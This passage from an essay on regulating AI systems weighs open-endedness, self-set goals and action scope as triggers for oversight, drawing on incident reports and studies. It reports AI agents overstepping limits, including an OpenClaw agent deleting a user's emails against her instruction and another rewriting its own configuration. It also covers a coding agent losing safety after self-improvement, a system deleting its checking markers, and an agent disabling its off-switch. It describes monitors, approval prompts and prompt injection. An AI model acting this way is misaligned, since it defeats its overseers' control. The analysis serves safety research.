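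Their argument is stronger when put in terms of sampling. If a system stays the same and people use it in much the same way, an evaluator can test 10,000 outputs and estimate how often it will exceed the limit next year. That estimate loses its value if the system changes itself in the meantime, because the outputs came from a version that no longer exists. Sheth and colleagues add that a fixed reward helps evaluators predict behaviour, since behaviour that earns a high reward is more likely than behaviour that earns a low one, and that open-ended systems have no such reward. That is less true of the three systems researchers have actually built, which all pursue a score their builders chose.

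Experiments can test whether safety declines as systems change. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent that writes down strategies from its past work and consults them later. Before it had any notes, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code, and 0.6% of attempts to obtain such code succeeded. After three rounds of note-taking on ordinary programming problems, it refused 54.4%, and 20.6% of attempts succeeded. An inspector who allowed at most 5% of attempts to succeed would have passed the agent before the three rounds and failed it afterwards, although nobody had retrained the underlying model or tried to corrupt it.

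Shao and colleagues also repeated the Absolute Zero training on two models for 200 steps, testing their responses to harmful requests every ten steps. The models' safety gradually declined, even though the puzzles were about programming and gave them no practice at anything harmful. Zhao and colleagues had already seen one version of their model produce a worrying passage of reasoning, which they called an "uh-oh moment".

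In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave agents records of past cases and the ratings that customers or patients had left. A customer-service agent could learn from these records that refunds bring good ratings, and start offering refunds to people who hadn't asked. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose what had earned good ratings over what served the people involved. Shao and colleagues wrote the records by hand to encourage this choice, so the figure doesn't show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

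The experiments support the claim that a single check goes out of date. But the coding agent only took notes while working on problems people had chosen, so it was barely open-ended. The danger Shao and colleagues measured comes from a system changing after its test, and many systems do that without inventing tasks.

### The oversight that would follow

Sheth and colleagues want testing to continue throughout a system's life, with tests that become harder as the system becomes more capable. Testing this often could be expensive. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 agents in about two weeks, or nearly six a day, and a full safety evaluation of each would slow it drastically. Sheth and colleagues therefore suggest layers of supervision, in which a cheap monitor screens everything and passes doubtful cases to a more expensive one. Zhang and colleagues already saved money on ability tests in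 a similar way. Each new agent attempted ten SWE-bench problems, those that passed attempted 50 more, and only the strongest attempted another 140.

Another remedy is to restrict what a system may change about itself. Sheth and colleagues cite a report about OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that can run a user's email, calendar and other accounts. One OpenClaw agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. If each edit to the file had required a person's approval, the user would have learned of the change on the first night. Sheth and colleagues also propose a limit on how much each output may differ from the one before, so that human reviewers can keep up. Zhang and colleagues raise the option of a component that the system can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest of the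 system. Their experience with the deleted markers suggests that the checking code should also be hidden from the system.

Sheth and colleagues would also like supervision to change as the system does. They suggest that specialized overseers could develop alongside the main system and might even be open-ended themselves. That would help with unforeseen dangers, but by their own argument, a single check isn't enough for an overseer that keeps changing. Somebody would have to keep testing it, and a trigger based on open-endedness would put it under the same strict rules as the main system.

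Sheth and colleagues want most of this work done before deployment. They call on governments to require audits of sufficiently capable open-ended systems, and on companies to test their safeguards rigorously. They are less clear about whether development should wait too. They write in their central statement that the risks need attention "before further development", but tell critics that they don't want broad limits on development. The more moderate reading, that only deployment should wait, is easier to defend, because research can continue under precautions like those Zhang and colleagues took with the Darwin Gödel Machine. They ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited network access, and kept a record of every change to its code.

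Developers have their own reasons to want some of this control. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a challenge for the more open-ended approaches is to keep the process improving and stop it from degenerating. A developer would therefore probably pay for some monitoring even if no law required it. But the developer would be watching for falling scores, and could miss a loss of safety. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe while it was learning to do its job.

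Sheth and colleagues don't treat open-endedness alone as sufficient reason for strict rules. They accept weaker guarantees for art and games, and say their main concern is unconstrained deployment where failures could be severe or irreversible. That amounts to a trigger with two conditions, open-endedness and high stakes. It would exempt the Go program and many useful safety tools, such as systems that keep inventing new attacks on a chatbot so that its developer can fix the weaknesses. The remaining question is how many dangerous systems it would miss.

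### The deleted emails

Few deployed systems would meet the first condition today. Sheth and colleagues say that fully open-ended systems are not yet widely deployed, and *Hyperagents* reports useful improvements in limited tests but does not establish that they can continue indefinitely. Sheth and colleagues use examples from existing agents to show that the risks are already visible. One of their leading examples is an OpenClaw agent that deleted a user's email.

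The user was Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she had been testing OpenClaw for some weeks on a small inbox, where it worked well, and she then connected it to her real one. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 emails. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer hosting it.

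According to Yue's account, as recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent lost her instruction to seek approval when its software condensed earlier text. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the software condenses the earlier part of a long job when it reaches that limit. The test inbox had been too small to cause the problem. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake".

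Nothing in this story is open-ended. Yue assigned the agent to sort the inbox, and it carried on after losing the condition she had attached. It didn't propose a new task or build on an earlier discovery, and deleting old emails isn't original behaviour. A strict open-endedness trigger would have missed the agent, and so would a goal-formation trigger. A setting that prevented the agent from deleting anything would have saved the emails, regardless of which instructions it had lost.

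Sheth and colleagues anticipate this objection. They say that many current systems lie on a continuum between models that never change and fully open-ended agents, and that agents with lasting memories or the ability to modify themselves already show some of the same risks in a weaker form. The reply has some force. Shao and colleagues found this weaker form in their note-taking agent, and the OpenClaw agent that rewrote its own instructions is further along the continuum than the one that deleted Yue's emails. Even the email case is similar in one way, because the text governing the agent's behaviour was no longer the text Yue had tested.

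But a trigger needs a threshold, and a continuum doesn't provide one. A rule that applied to any system with lasting memory would cover a chatbot that remembers its user's birthday, while one that required full open-endedness would cover almost nothing now in use. A more workable trigger would be a significant change since the last safety check, whether in a system's code, its memory or the access people have given it. That rule would have required a new test after the coding agent's three rounds of note-taking, and another when Yue moved her agent from the test inbox to the real one. A test on a copy of the full inbox could have shown the instruction disappearing before any real email was at risk.

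## The view that assigned goals already do serious harm

Summer Yue's agent deleted her email while doing a job she had given it. Critics of the goal-formation trigger think most serious harm from automated systems happens this way. If the worst recorded harms came from systems pursuing assigned goals, a trigger based on self-set goals would have missed all of them.

Six well-known cases test that claim. Official inquiries and regulators have documented four of them in detail. People still disagree about AI's role in the fifth, the missile strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab. In the sixth, US states are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT and have so far only made allegations.

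### Two systems that followed fixed rules

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. Knight's programmers had given it that job, and it learned nothing from data. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US stock-market regulator, the program's failure on 1 August 2012 had been years in the making:

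1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that told Power Peg when it had filled an order. Nobody tested Power Peg again after the change.
3. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg.
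4. On 1 August customers' orders arrived with that switch on. Seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which went on sending orders because nothing told it to stop.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, its computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. During the crisis, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

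The missing checks would have taken little effort. A second technician could have noticed the forgotten server, and a program comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it could have caught the excess. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it hadn't connected the limit to any system that could stop the orders.

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits, used even simpler rules. The Department of Human Services developed it to look for overpayments going back to 2010–11. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), in which Australia's financial regulator, APRA, summarises the public inquiry, the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging". This meant taking a person's annual income from tax records and assuming that they had earned it evenly over the year.

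Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging spreads her earnings over 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each. She seems to have hidden A$1,000 every fortnight while on benefits, and the government sends her a bill.

Mortgage Business reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people from July 2015 to November 2019. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices (Community Legal Centres Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*).

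Checking what people earned while claiming benefits would have exposed the false debts. In her preface to the inquiry's report, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, the commissioner calls averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". Legal checks were also missing or had no effect. The New Daily reports evidence that officials ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was lawful.

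### A Dutch model that learned whom to suspect

The Dutch tax authority also wanted to find people who had received too much, in this case in childcare benefits. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), it used a model that scored each application for the risk of being inaccurate. Unlike Robodebt, this model learned from data which features of a claim to treat as warning signs. NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021) reports that between April 2013 and July 2020 the model gave high risk scores to people with low incomes, while people with high incomes escaped inspection.

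The tax authority assigned the model the goal of finding risky claims, and the model learned to use low income as one of its signals. This was a way to pursue the assigned goal, though it might sound like the system had an aim of its own.

*System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) estimates that the anti-fraud policy built on this model wrongly treated 26,000 people as deliberate frauds. Many parents ended up destitute. A disproportionate number of those accused had an immigrant background, according to the AI Incident Database, and the scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. The country's data protection authority found that the tax office had broken the law by treating dual nationality as a possible risk. *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (Dutch News, 2022) reports that the authority fined the office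 €2.75 million and later fined the finance ministry €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

The system included a human check, in which officials examined the claims that the model scored highest. But they could learn nothing from these claims about the ones the model didn't flag. To find out whether the scores were fair, the tax authority would also have had to inspect a random sample of claims and compare the results.

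### A test car that wasn't allowed to brake hard

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's engineers had given the car its objective of driving itself on public roads. Such cars use learned models to recognize what their sensors detect, and fixed rules about what the car may do.

Both parts failed in Herzberg's case. Fortune (2018), citing the preliminary investigation, reports that the sensors detected her about six seconds before impact. The software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. With 1.3 seconds left, it determined that the car needed to brake hard, but Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) adds that the system wasn't designed to avoid an imminent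 collision.

That left the human operator as the last check. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, identified her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been operating the car for about 19 minutes. It is hard to stay alert while a machine drives, and a rule that required only human supervision would have counted this car as supervised.

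### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) reports Iran's count of at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The US State Department told CNN that the Trump administration did not find their report credible.

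The US military was using the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines learned models with military databases. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, a Pentagon official said that Maven merges satellite images, radar and other information into one picture of the battlefield and proposes ways to carry out a strike. Commanders set the objective of hitting military sites. People dispute how much Maven influenced the choice of this site.

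Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that former officials and others familiar with the campaign blame people for the strike. They say the compound had probably been on a target list that analysts built over decades, and that reviewers missed new walls and a separate entrance visible from space. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search turned up the school. The Decoder, relaying the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note and the military's systems didn't share information.

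A later Bloomberg investigation attributes a larger role to Maven. According to EconoTimes' summary, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), military records still labelled the school site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the targets it recommended for the first day. Some staff trusted the recommendations too much, and the specialists who assess harm to civilians never examined the site.

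These accounts can be reconciled. People let a record go out of date, the software turned it into a recommendation, and people approved that recommendation. Speed probably made the approval less careful. The Decoder reports roughly 1,000 suggested targets on the first day, and checking each for half an hour would have taken 500 hours. The Pentagon had not published its own inquiry by late October, so the division of blame may change, but in every account people set the objective.

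### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, accusing it of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They say in their complaints that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

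OpenAI assigned ChatGPT the broad goal of answering its users. If the states can prove their claims, the missing check would be a test of how the chatbot behaves in long conversations with children and people in crisis. An unassigned goal could also matter most in this case. A chatbot that has learned to please people may go along with a user's delusion for much the same reason the shop agent praised a bad window display. But the chatbot would have learned that goal rather than set it for itself, so a trigger for self-set goals would miss it.

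### What "doing what it was set to do" means

Critics sometimes put their claim more strongly and say that these systems did exactly what people set them to do. That is true of only some of them:

| System | Fixed or learned | Did it do what its owners wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| Knight's order router | Fixed rules | No, because it ran code that Knight had abandoned |
| Robodebt | Fixed rules | Yes, but the method was unlawful |
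| Dutch risk model | Learned | Mostly, though some of its signals were discriminatory |
| Uber's test car | Learned recognition with fixed limits on braking | No, because it was meant to avoid people |
| Maven | Learned models working from military databases | It proposed targets quickly, but this one was a school |
| ChatGPT | Learned | In dispute |

The defensible version of this view is about where the objective came from. An assigned goal can do harm because people chose a bad goal, because the system pursues it by a bad method, or because the system fails to achieve it. Whichever of these caused the harm, a goal-formation trigger would have missed all six systems because people had assigned their goals.

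The trigger would have missed all four cases that involved learned models, including the deadliest of the six. Supporters of the trigger could fairly object that the other two, Knight's router and Robodebt, weren't AI, since the EU AI Act doesn't cover software that only carries out rules people wrote.

### What the incident databases add

Public databases of AI incidents cover far more cases, and in 2025 and 2026 they recorded harm from quite different kinds of system. Their 2026 entries include military targeting software and the OpenClaw agent that deleted Yue's email. People set the objective in both, as they did in the 15 cases that Adewumi and colleagues collected, several of them from 2025. Even the AI models that broke into outside computers during tests in 2026 were working on tasks people had given them.

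The databases are much less useful for measuring how often each kind of system does harm, because of the way they find their cases. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarize incidents in the news. OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an entry dated 13 March, states that algorithmic recommendations contributed to the Minab strike and gives a toll of over 175, higher than the Iranian count. Five days later, Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts. A second entry for the same strike, OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), appeared in April and explains its classification by noting that a news article "explicitly mentions an AI system". Anyone counting entries would count this strike twice and treat its disputed cause as settled.

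The AI Incident Database works from published reports that people submit and editors review. This helps with accuracy, but the database can't list a harm until somebody connects it to software. In the Dutch case that took years. According to the database's account, the tax authority's use of algorithms drew little attention even when the government fell. A bombing is recorded within days, while a model that scores poor families unfairly may never be. The databases therefore probably undercount narrow systems whose harms draw little attention. That would strengthen the critics' case, but the databases can't be used to measure the size of the undercount.

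The six cases also include only systems that people connect with harm, so they can show which dangerous systems a trigger would have missed, but not how many harmless systems it would have caught. A trigger covering every system with an assigned goal would have caught all six, but it would also cover pocket calculators. Critics need some other property to separate Knight's router from a calculator, such as what the system can do without approval.

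### Why the record can't settle the matter

Systems that set their own goals have hardly been deployed, so it would be surprising if they had caused many disasters. Their absence from the record is what anyone would expect to see, whether they are safe or extremely dangerous. This is a base-rate problem: the number of disasters from a kind of system depends on how many such systems are in use as well as on how dangerous each one is. Some invented numbers show how misleading a simple count can be:

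| Kind of system | Number in use | Chance of a disaster per system per year | Disasters expected per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues assigned goals | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Sets its own goals | 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |

In this example, a system that sets its own goals is 1,000 times as dangerous as one that doesn't. There is still about a 90% chance that all ten systems that set their own goals get through a given year without a disaster. A journalist covering that year would probably report around ten disasters from assigned goals and none from self-set ones, and a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that systems that set their own goals are less dangerous.

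Ten systems are too few for a clean record to rule out even a high risk. If each had a 26% chance of causing a disaster within the year, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that none of them did. Ruling out a yearly risk above 0.1% with the same confidence would require about 3,000 systems to run for a year without a disaster. Even that assumes that the systems fail independently and that next year's are like this year's, and neither is likely if developers keep making them more capable.

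The six cases also can't be used to estimate an accident rate. People remember them because they were disasters, so they aren't a random sample of automated systems.

Even so, Robodebt alone is enough to refute the claim that danger *begins* with self-set goals. It remains open whether self-set goals would add a different kind of danger. The record can't settle that, so any answer has to rest on how a system that sets its own goals might behave and what people could do about it.

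### Whether these harms were bounded and correctable

Supporters of the goal-formation trigger can reasonably reply that the damage in each of the six cases was limited. Robodebt could only send bills to people who had received benefits, and Knight's losses ended when its staff stopped the orders. None of the systems did anything to keep people from switching it off. Existing law also applied to most of them. The SEC punished Knight under a rule already in force, an Australian court ruled Robodebt unlawful, and the Dutch regulator issued fines. Supporters fear a system that nobody can stop, because its damage would have no obvious limit.

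On this view, the trigger isn't meant to catch Knight's router, which financial regulators should deal with, so missing a trading error isn't a fault in it. That is a fair defence of the trigger as an addition to other rules. But anyone who wants heightened oversight to start only with self-set goals still has to say what should protect people from another scheme like Robodebt.

Existing law also did less in these cases than the reply suggests. In Knight's case, it allowed the SEC to punish the firm afterwards but had not produced the required controls. The rule that Knight broke required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders, and it had applied for more than a year. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 it had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally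 used test data in the live market. According to the SEC, Knight fixed that problem but didn't ask whether other systems could also send bad orders. The rule also required the chief executive to certify each year that the controls complied. In March 2012 he certified only that Knight had "processes" for complying, and he didn't notice the difference.

The reply also assumes that people will notice the harm while they can still stop it, but some harm is over before anyone can step in. The operator of Uber's car had at most a few seconds, and correcting the target list afterwards could not help the children in Minab. At Knight, senior staff saw a huge position building up when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where it was coming from, so they didn't know in time which system to switch off.

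Other harm is so slow and scattered that nobody sees a pattern. The Dutch model ran for more than seven years. Each family saw only its own dispute with the tax office and couldn't tell that thousands of other low-income families had also received high scores. Fixing one such system doesn't necessarily fix the next. Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports that the data protection authority found in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed" since the parliamentary inquiry into the scandal.

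In Australia, Robodebt was facing heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Tribunal members also rejected its use of income averaging in numerous cases, yet the government kept the scheme going until November 2019. This is a difficulty for the argument from responsibility, in which an assigned goal is valuable because a person can withdraw it. Ministers and officials could have withdrawn Robodebt's goal at any time, but they left it in place for more than four years.

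Stopping Robodebt didn't undo all the harm. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that the government reduced all debts based on averaging to zero in 2020, and a settlement that The New Daily values at A$1.2 billion followed a class action. Repaying false debts, even with interest, can't bring back the people who died after receiving the notices. The deaths of Elaine Herzberg and the children in Minab are also irreversible.

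Still, the reply is right that harm that can't be undone is different from harm that can't be stopped. Robodebt's software stopped raising debts from averaged income once the government changed its mind. If a system could prevent people from stopping it, changing their minds would not be enough. Even a small chance of that could justify special precautions. But the six cases give no reason to think that a system must set its own goals to be able to block a shutdown. They also provide several reasons to oversee trading programs and benefit models in the meantime.

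## The view that oversight should depend on the actions a system is allowed to take

Supporters of an action-scope trigger argue that a system can do harm only through the actions open to it, whatever its goals, so oversight should get stricter as those actions reach further and become harder to undo. Knight's order router and a pocket calculator both have assigned goals, but the calculator can only display a number, while the router could trade millions of shares without human approval, so the router would need stricter oversight.

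The AI company Anthropic reasons this way about Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous:

- It is overeager and goes beyond what the user would approve.
- It misjudges how far the effects of an action will spread.
- An attacker has planted instructions in something it reads.
- The model is pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it doesn't currently see in practice.

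In all four cases, the defence is to block the action. Software can stop an agent from deleting a database whatever the agent's reason for trying. Regulators may also like this approach because they can read a list of an agent's permissions before it starts work, which they can't do for the goals it will form later.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore has turned the idea into detailed guidance for companies, written by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the January launch statement from the digital ministry (MDDI), describes the framework as the first of its kind. IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

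IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) treats risk as a combination of how severe a harm would be and how likely it is. Three of its factors matter most here:

| Factor | What it affects | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of actions | Severity | The agent can only read a database | It can also change the database |
| Reversibility | Severity | It schedules meetings | It emails people outside the company |
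| Level of autonomy | Likelihood | It follows a fixed procedure | It chooses every step itself |

Other factors include the sensitivity of the data, the complexity of the task and the agent's exposure to outside systems. None of them concerns who set the agent's goal. IMDA uses "autonomy" to mean an agent's freedom to decide how to act towards a goal.

A supporter of the goal-formation trigger could reply that self-set goals affect the likelihood of harm, because a system with such a goal might use its permissions in ways nobody planned. That seems right, and a company could include self-set goals in its assessment. But they wouldn't change the severity, because an agent that can only write reports into a folder can't empty a bank account, even with a very bad goal.

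IMDA recommends giving each agent only the tools and data its task requires. For example, a coding assistant that already has the relevant documentation may not need to search the web. No one should be able to give an agent more authority than they have. Companies can also make agents follow fixed procedures and confine risky work, such as running code, to an isolated environment with limited access to networks and data.

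For some actions, IMDA wants a person's approval first. These include:

- high-stakes decisions, such as final decisions in healthcare or law;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments;
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- anything the user has chosen to control, such as purchases above a certain amount.

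Each approval point triggers oversight of one action rather than the whole system. A false alarm therefore causes an interruption, which is much less of a burden than an unnecessary licence.

In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, which sells business software, did this sorting by scoring each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles about 60% of requests by itself, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample later. For another 30%, such as diagnosing failed connections between programs, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer decides. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

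Dayos puts requests for access in the first group and counts them as fully reversible. But someone who has read a confidential file still knows what it says after the company withdraws access. A company that scores only whether an action can be reversed, and not whether its consequences can be, will underestimate the risk.

### One personal agent, six actions

Suppose a freelance translator gives an agent access to her email, calendar and payments. IMDA's factors suggest treating six of its actions like this:

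| Action | Why | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Check her calendar for a free afternoon | It reads data and changes nothing | Free |
| Draft a reply to a client and leave it unsent | Nobody else sees it until someone sends it | Free |
| Move her Thursday run to Friday | It affects only her, and she can move it back | Logged |
| Archive last year's newsletters | It changes her mailbox, but she can restore them | Logged |
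| Send a client a price for a job | She can't take it back, and the client may hold her to it | Approval required |
| Pay a $300 invoice | She may not get the money back | Approval required |

"Logged" here means that the agent acts at once and gives her a list of changes she can check and undo. In its advice on OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email, IMDA recommends logging every action. The free actions would therefore leave a record too, though she wouldn't have to read it.

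Small details can change how much oversight an action needs. If the agent permanently deleted the newsletters instead of archiving them, it would need approval. If her Thursday appointment were with a trainer who charges for late changes, moving it would affect somebody else and cost her money. A permission labelled "edit calendar" covers both kinds of appointment, so software that relies on the label will sometimes apply the wrong level of oversight.

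The sorting also produces false alarms. The translator would have to approve a message of just "thanks", because it can't be unsent. She could exempt short replies to people she knows, or let the agent pay bills below $20. IMDA also advises against a single all-powerful agent. If she used separate agents for email and payments, a malicious email that fooled the email agent couldn't make it spend her money.

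### A formula for impact

Sorting actions by hand is slow, and nobody can list every action in advance, so researchers looked for a formula that would let a system estimate the impact of its own actions. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced an influential method, attainable utility preservation, for systems that learn by maximizing a reward.

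The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals alongside its task. The agent loses some reward whenever an action changes how well it could achieve those goals, compared with doing nothing. The auxiliary goals can be random. Breaking an expensive machine, for example, interferes with many possible goals, so an agent that protects its ability to achieve random goals will probably also protect much of what people care about.

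In the formula, *s* is the current situation, *a* an action and ∅ the option of doing nothing. *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) is the reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The penalty adds up the changes across all the auxiliary goals:

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) − *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, ∅)|

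To make the penalty comparable between situations, the formula divides it by the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals if it does nothing:

Scale(*s*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, ∅)

The agent then maximizes its ordinary reward *R* minus the scaled penalty:

*R*<sub>AUP</sub>(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

The designer chooses λ, and a higher value makes the agent more cautious.

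Suppose the translator's agent has to clear her inbox. It earns 1 for deleting the old messages and 0.8 for archiving them, since archived messages still take up space. Its two auxiliary goals are finding an old receipt and storing large files. With invented numbers and λ = 0.5, the calculation looks like this:

| Action | Ability to find a receipt | Ability to store files | Penalty | Ordinary reward | Reward after penalty |
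|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete | 0 | 11 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 1 | 1 − 0.5 × 11/20 = 0.725 |
| Archive | 9 | 10 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.5 × 1/20 = 0.775 |

The agent would delete the messages if the penalty didn't make archiving them score higher. At any value of λ below 0.4, it would delete them despite the penalty.

Deleting also frees some storage, and the formula penalizes that gain. Turner and colleagues count gains as well as losses because an agent that expects people to switch it off can increase its ability to achieve almost anything by avoiding the shutdown. A penalty for losses alone would not cover this. Penalizing gains therefore discourages an agent from escaping control or collecting power, whatever its goal.

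Turner and colleagues tested the method in tiny grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a square without, for example, pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck. As few as five random auxiliary goals produced cautious behaviour. But in a test of whether the agent would disable its off-switch, the simplest version did. That version compared outcomes only one step ahead and would have been shut down two steps later, so the shutdown hardly affected the comparison. Turner and colleagues proposed looking further ahead.

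*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) then applied the method to larger simulated worlds, using a single random auxiliary goal. *Be Considerate* (2021) pointed out that the method's penalty measures the agent's own abilities, so it can miss effects on others. For example, deleting a stranger's only copy of a file might leave those abilities unchanged. The paper proposed an alternative that counts these effects.

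Language models changed how researchers approached the problem. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), work on side effects in language-model agents has mostly been testing. One test, ToolEmu, uses a language model to imitate the agent's tools so that researchers can see risky actions without real consequences.

Researchers still use penalties, however. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents did favours for one team that could harm an absent team. A penalty for side effects cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1% in cases designed as traps. It also reduced the share of favours the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Overman and Bayati adapt the original idea to language-model agents by combining the judgements of several overseers and adjusting the agent's caution as it works.

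None of this gives a regulator a number to write into law, because the score depends on which auxiliary goals and λ someone chose. Estimating an agent's ability to achieve each goal is also much harder in a real office than on a small grid. For now, companies mostly sort actions by hand and ask people to approve the risky ones.

### How well people approve

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied a situation close to the translator's. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of these overreaching actions.

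Some of these approvals were reasonable. For example, 88.2% of participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which would do little harm. Excluding that call, the approval rate falls to about 32%. But 35.3% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, the same share let it read recent bank transactions, and 20.6% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

Another group could set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They later approved 66.8% of the actions beyond the task that the assistant asked them about. The standing rules blocked less than asking about every action did.

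Professional testers did worse in a larger experiment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers worked with the coding agent while it asked permission for its commands. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. They caught about 17% of such commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

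Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making its checker the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. But that was equally true at the start of a session, so it doesn't explain why they got worse, whereas habit does. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, though most of those requests are probably safe.

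*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. An agent that learned its user's wishes from past approvals could therefore misinterpret approvals given out of fatigue as consent.

Even an attentive user may not understand a permission request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the permission request didn't explain what would happen. Permission to run a setup script, for example, looks routine but covers whatever code the script contains.

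People also overestimate how well they are checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants a coding agent that sometimes introduced faults. Participants usually noticed faults that made a test fail, but they often missed those that passed the available checks, while remaining highly confident.

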